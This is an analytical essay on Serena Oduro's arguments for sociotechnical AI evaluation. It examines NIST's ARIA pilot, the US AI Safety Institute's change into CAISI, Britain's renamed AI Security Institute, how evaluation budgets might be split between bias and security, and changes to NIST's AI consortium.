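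The procurement rule could have the most direct effect, because vendors would have to produce evidence to win a contract. A public housing authority could require the experiment with letting agents before it bought the screening tool. But Oduro and Kneese set no minimum standard for an evaluation, so a vendor might offer only a handful of interviews. The hiring proposal relied partly on the National AI Talent Surge, a recruitment drive under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked eight months after the brief appeared.

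Oduro and Kneese also write that early research shows significantly better outcomes when developers use sociotechnical approaches. They cite a handbook chapter and two books, one on search engines and one on the surveillance of truck drivers, but describe no comparison between systems built with and without these approaches. Their cases give good reason to think that technical tests miss important harms, but much less evidence of how many of those harms the proposed experts would catch, or at what cost.

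### The problem of rare and severe harms

Field evidence may come too late. Suppose a model gives someone serious help with a weapon in one of every million conversations. A trial in which 5,000 people each hold ten conversations would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one case. If the public then held 100 million conversations a day with the model, about 100 of them would include such help. Capability tests exist partly for this reason, since specialists can ask for dangerous help directly and repeatedly before release. The Tempe crash also supports this objection, since Uber was running a field test when its car killed a pedestrian.

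The layered approach addresses part of this. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" and write that developers can work on all three layers at once. They note that researchers can study some harms to users under controlled, safe conditions. For a weapons risk, a developer could ask novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. Comparing the results would measure how much the model helps people, without anyone making a weapon.

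Weidinger and colleagues concede that a system's direct effects at the systemic layer may remain unknown until after deployment, and they suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as an early guide. That is not enough for rare and severe harms, so capability tests should come first, and an alarming result can justify holding a model back without any field evidence. Oduro's position allows for this, because she and her colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation cannot prove it safe, which leaves open that such a test could prove it dangerous.

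### Real-world testing in 2025 and 2026

In *Reality Check*, published a year after the brief, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for testing AI in use. They propose red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn how common those failures are in ordinary use. They acknowledge that machine-learning practitioners find the sociotechnical framing hard to apply, and leave methods for analysing information about context to later work.

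NIST has tried a version of this in ARIA, the programme where Oduro had suggested detailed work on discrimination could be done. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines model testing, red teaming and field testing. When designing the programme, NIST envisaged field tests with several thousand people, under test or control conditions. Trials of that size could provide evidence of how people use a system before its full release, but they would still miss very rare harms.

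The pilot was much more modest. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder). None of these involved a decision about housing, work or credit. NIST concluded that evaluators could combine the three kinds of testing, but it was still developing ways to express uncertainty and cover a wider range of contexts. ARIA has no separate level for systemic impact, so it would not detect one applicant's rejection by landlords across a whole city. NIST has continued the work under the Trump administration, publishing the pilot report in November 2025 and a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

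## Which harms come first, and who decides

A public institute that tests AI has limited staff and money, so someone has to choose which harms it looks for. Oduro wrote about that choice in June 2025, two weeks after the Trump administration announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argues that governments are steering research towards threats to the state and away from AI's "most documented harms", which she says include bias and discrimination. She wrote the essay alone, and its tone is angrier than her 2024 essay's. She accuses governments and technology firms of "a gluttonous pursuit of power", but she does not ask anyone to stop security work.

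### A request at the founding workshop

Oduro traces the problem to the Biden administration. NIST held a workshop for the new institute on 17 November 2023, partly to define what working groups the wider community needed, according to NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023). The workshop slides, Tabassi and Taylor's *A USAISI Workshop*, list four proposed groups. Three would cover generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, and the evaluation of AI capabilities, including by red teaming. The fourth, Society and Technology, would work on standards and on applying NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

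Oduro writes that at the workshop she asked for all the groups, not only Society and Technology, to consider civil society's concerns, because bias and discrimination affect evaluation, red teaming and synthetic content. By her account, NIST did not take up her suggestion and turned the Society and Technology group into one called Safety & Security. She calls this "an early harbinger" of the conflict between AI safety efforts and the need to address AI issues that affect the public.

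NIST's documents support part of this account. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, listed the consortium's five actual groups the following June: Risk Management for Generative AI, Synthetic Content, Capability Evaluations, Red-Teaming, and Safety & Security. Society and Technology was not on the list, but that does not show that Safety & Security replaced it. Some of Society and Technology's planned work may have moved to the risk management group. NIST also had not proposed Society and Technology as a group on discrimination, so its absence is weaker evidence that NIST retreated from that subject than the change of names suggests.

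At the same June 2024 meeting, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its plan to test frontier models with an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. The institute was already emphasizing security at least seven months before President Trump took office. This supports Oduro's argument that the problem predates CAISI, but it also makes the 2025 change look smaller.

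### CAISI and the British institute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and rival systems, and look for back doors in foreign models. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The statement does not mention bias or discrimination, and it gives no role to universities or civil society.

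Oduro's description of CAISI as more focused on national security and American competitiveness is therefore accurate. She goes beyond the statement when she writes that the government's interest in collaborating on AI safety "is over". Commerce had promised to keep testing dangerous capabilities with companies and other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes one such effort, a group of agencies that tests models for national security risks. The institute set up the group before the renaming, and the group has grown under CAISI.

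Other observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Both have a point, because the security tests continued but the government changed its account of whom they were for.

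Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Oduro correctly quotes the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, as saying that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". She presents this as a shift, but Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Critics still objected, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

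Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament a better answer. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with bias "in other places", including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supported "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". Oduro does not discuss this division of labour. It is reasonable if the fairness programme has enough money and the two groups of staff talk to each other, though Kyle gave no budget for either. The two groups have since become more separate, because the AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

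Oduro explains both changes by arguing that governments now study the harms that most threaten the nation state. She writes that these include sexual images of children but not bias and discrimination. The CAISI announcement partly supports her explanation. If the test were whether a risk is "demonstrable", bias would easily pass. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes a study in which she and her colleagues wrote to ChatGPT in ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English contained 25 per cent more demeaning content. In another study, only 16 per cent of the pictures that image generators made of financial analysts included women, who hold 43.9 per cent of those jobs in the United States. Commerce must have had another reason for choosing the risks it did, and its statement points to national security and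 competition with other countries.

### The priority argument

Oduro's argument about research funding takes up one sentence of the essay. She writes that directing research attention away from the most documented harms, at a time when the government is cutting research money, holds back research and leaves the public vulnerable. She names workers, women, children, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people among those exposed. Combined with the conclusion of her 2024 essay, the argument runs as follows:

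1. Governments have a limited and shrinking budget for AI research.
2. Money and attention that go to security are not available for other harms.
3. Bias and discrimination are among the best-documented harms, and people suffer them now.
4. If research on them shrinks, those people lose protection.
5. Public AI institutes should therefore give these harms a central place.

The conclusion is about how to divide a budget, and Oduro does not say what the shares should be. A government could accept this conclusion and still test models for weapons knowledge.

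The second step needs more evidence than she provides. Renaming an institute does not by itself change its spending, and the essay has no figures for what either institute had spent on bias. If Hogarth is right that the British institute always worked on security, the renaming took little away from research on discrimination. The complaint would then be that the institute had neglected the subject from the beginning.

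The fourth step also assumes that the victims need more research. The people whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud needed a fast appeal and compensation more than another study. The argument is strongest for measurement guidelines, where a lack of research does hold up progress. Oduro and her co-authors found in 2022 that developers lacked guidelines for analysing discriminatory effects, and NIST routinely writes guidelines of this kind.

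### Ten evaluation teams

The trade-offs are easier to see in a hypothetical institute with ten teams of ten people, where each team can finish one full evaluation of a new model before release. Three teams work on cyberattacks, three on chemical and biological weapons, two on loss of human control, one on phishing and one on abusive sexual imagery.

If every post goes to security specialists, the institute completes all ten evaluations, but nobody examines hiring or tenant-screening software. The imagery team may also approve a detector that misses abusive images of gay men, because nobody is assigned to compare its performance across groups.

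Suppose the director replaces one cyber team with a bias team. The institute now completes nine security evaluations, and one type of cyberattack goes untested. In return, ten people can run a serious study of how rental agents use a screening tool. But unless the bias team also reviews the other teams' work, it becomes the "separate bucket" that Oduro warns against, and the institute may still miss the faulty image detector.

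The director could instead put one bias specialist in each team. This also takes ten posts from security, but all ten evaluations go ahead, each with nine-tenths of its former security staff. The imagery team catches the fault in its detector, and the phishing team tests warnings on people of different ages. The specialist on a pathogen team will probably find little to do, since the team would block the same instructions whatever an attacker's prejudices. The tenant-screening tool again goes untested, because it is not a security threat and no team is responsible for it. This arrangement would therefore miss most of the harms that Oduro wrote about before 2024.

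A mixture works better. Two specialists could join the imagery and phishing teams, where the link with discrimination is well supported or at least plausible, and the other eight could form a small bias team. Oduro made a similar request in 2023, asking for civil society's concerns to be included in every group and for a Society and Technology group as well. The mixture still leaves ten fewer posts for security. If the people in those posts would have discovered that a new model could break into hospital computers, the loss would be very serious.

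### Documented harm and expected harm

That possibility leads to the main objection to the priority argument, which is that a government's budget should reflect what could happen and how bad it would be, as well as the harms already documented. Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongly cuts off 10,000 people every year, and AI creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that would injure 20 million. The attack's expected toll is 20,000 injuries a year, but there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 years would pass without an attack to document.

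The objection does not settle the matter. By the same arithmetic, if the true chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll falls to 2,000 a year, and nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to choose between the two figures. A wrongful loss of benefits is also a different injury from a wound in an attack, so comparing the number of people harmed does not show how much weight each harm deserves. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf pointed out in 2023 that people often never learn that an algorithm affected them, so the record probably understates present harm as well.

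Evidence of the danger AI poses in cybersecurity has grown since Oduro wrote. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. An ability to hack is not yet a documented harm, but by holding back its own product, Anthropic treated the danger as more than speculation. That strengthens the case for the cyber teams. It gives much less support to work on pathogens or loss of control, which needs its own evidence.

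Technical expertise alone cannot rank the harms, because the ranking depends on uncertain probabilities and on judgements about which injuries matter most. This is the best support for the essay's closing demand that government, industry, academia, civil society and the public should all have power over AI policy. Officials cannot share details of a possible weapon with hundreds of organisations, but they could still let outsiders argue over how many of the ten teams should work on weapons.

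### What happened to the consortium

Such an argument could have taken place in the consortium. When NIST founded it, the agency asked in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) for members with expertise in any of a long list of subjects, including AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness and "socio-technical methodologies".

In March 2025, before CAISI existed, the magazine Wired reported that NIST had changed its research agreements with the institute's partners. As Smith recounts, the agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* gives a similar account of Wired's report. People who worry about discrimination and people who worry about catastrophe had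 competed for the institute's attention, and the change removed terms that both groups used. Those who worry about discrimination lost more, because CAISI kept the work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while Commerce gave it no task on discrimination.

Oduro noted in June 2025 that the consortium still had its original purpose "for now", and doubted that future collaboration in it could succeed. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members, with a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. It announced six task groups:

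- **Testing standards:** early drafts of standards for checking whether a system is fit for its purpose.
- **Annotation:** tools for assessing risks and impacts in NIST's ARIA programme.
- **Evaluation methods:** gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL):** misinformation, information leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
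- **Documentation:** standard templates for describing data, models and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** a group from the old consortium that NIST is restarting.

Only BENGAL has "bias" in its name, and it aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST is running it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and did not mention discrimination when describing it. The annotation group is more useful to Oduro's side, since she suggested in 2024 that ARIA might develop detailed guidance on discrimination.

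By October 2026 NIST was inviting organisations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". The new list of expertise keeps governance, economics and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits) and adds security vulnerabilities. It omits safety, fairness, responsible AI, sociotechnical methods and red teaming.

Membership remains open to organisations of every kind, including foreign ones, so Oduro's fear that collaboration would end has not fully come true. But members have less freedom to argue in public. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement limits what they may say about the consortium to one approved paragraph, and they must send NIST any draft opinion article for clearance. A member would apparently have to show the agency criticism like Oduro's before publishing it.

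### From federal standards to the states

Oduro's next publication on the subject, *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, November 2025), rejects the common advice that researchers need only "translate" their findings into language officials can use. It uses two case studies to argue that meaningful relationships with policymakers are the key to bringing sociotechnical research into AI governance.

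Oduro's experience at the 2023 workshop fits this view. Her request was short and easy to understand, so it probably did not fail because of poor translation. But the relationships that researchers build can end when an election replaces the officials, and companies can build them too, usually with more money and staff. Commerce officially designated CAISI as industry's main contact, and a researcher's good relations with individual staff do little to offset that. The two cases in which relationships helped are too few to show how often they are enough.

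Oduro now leads Data & Society's policy work in the states. The organisation's unsigned page *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes a network of more than 500 researchers, practitioners and government leaders that works closely with its policy team. The network's partners include governors' offices, legislators and representatives of state attorneys general. The article recommends this kind of lasting contact, and state officials may be more willing to listen.

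However, state officials do not necessarily share the sociotechnical approach. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research on human-computer interaction. The researchers stress that AI's risks arise from technology and society together, while the committees tend to treat each risk in isolation. Oduro will therefore have to repeat to the states some of the arguments she made to NIST.

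Congress could still change the federal position. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

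Those main powers address danger rather than discrimination, so a regulator could use them against a biased lending model only if the law defined danger broadly enough. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might help someone an AI system wrongly rejected for a job, depending on what counts as an action. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could presumably keep requiring bias tests for hiring software.
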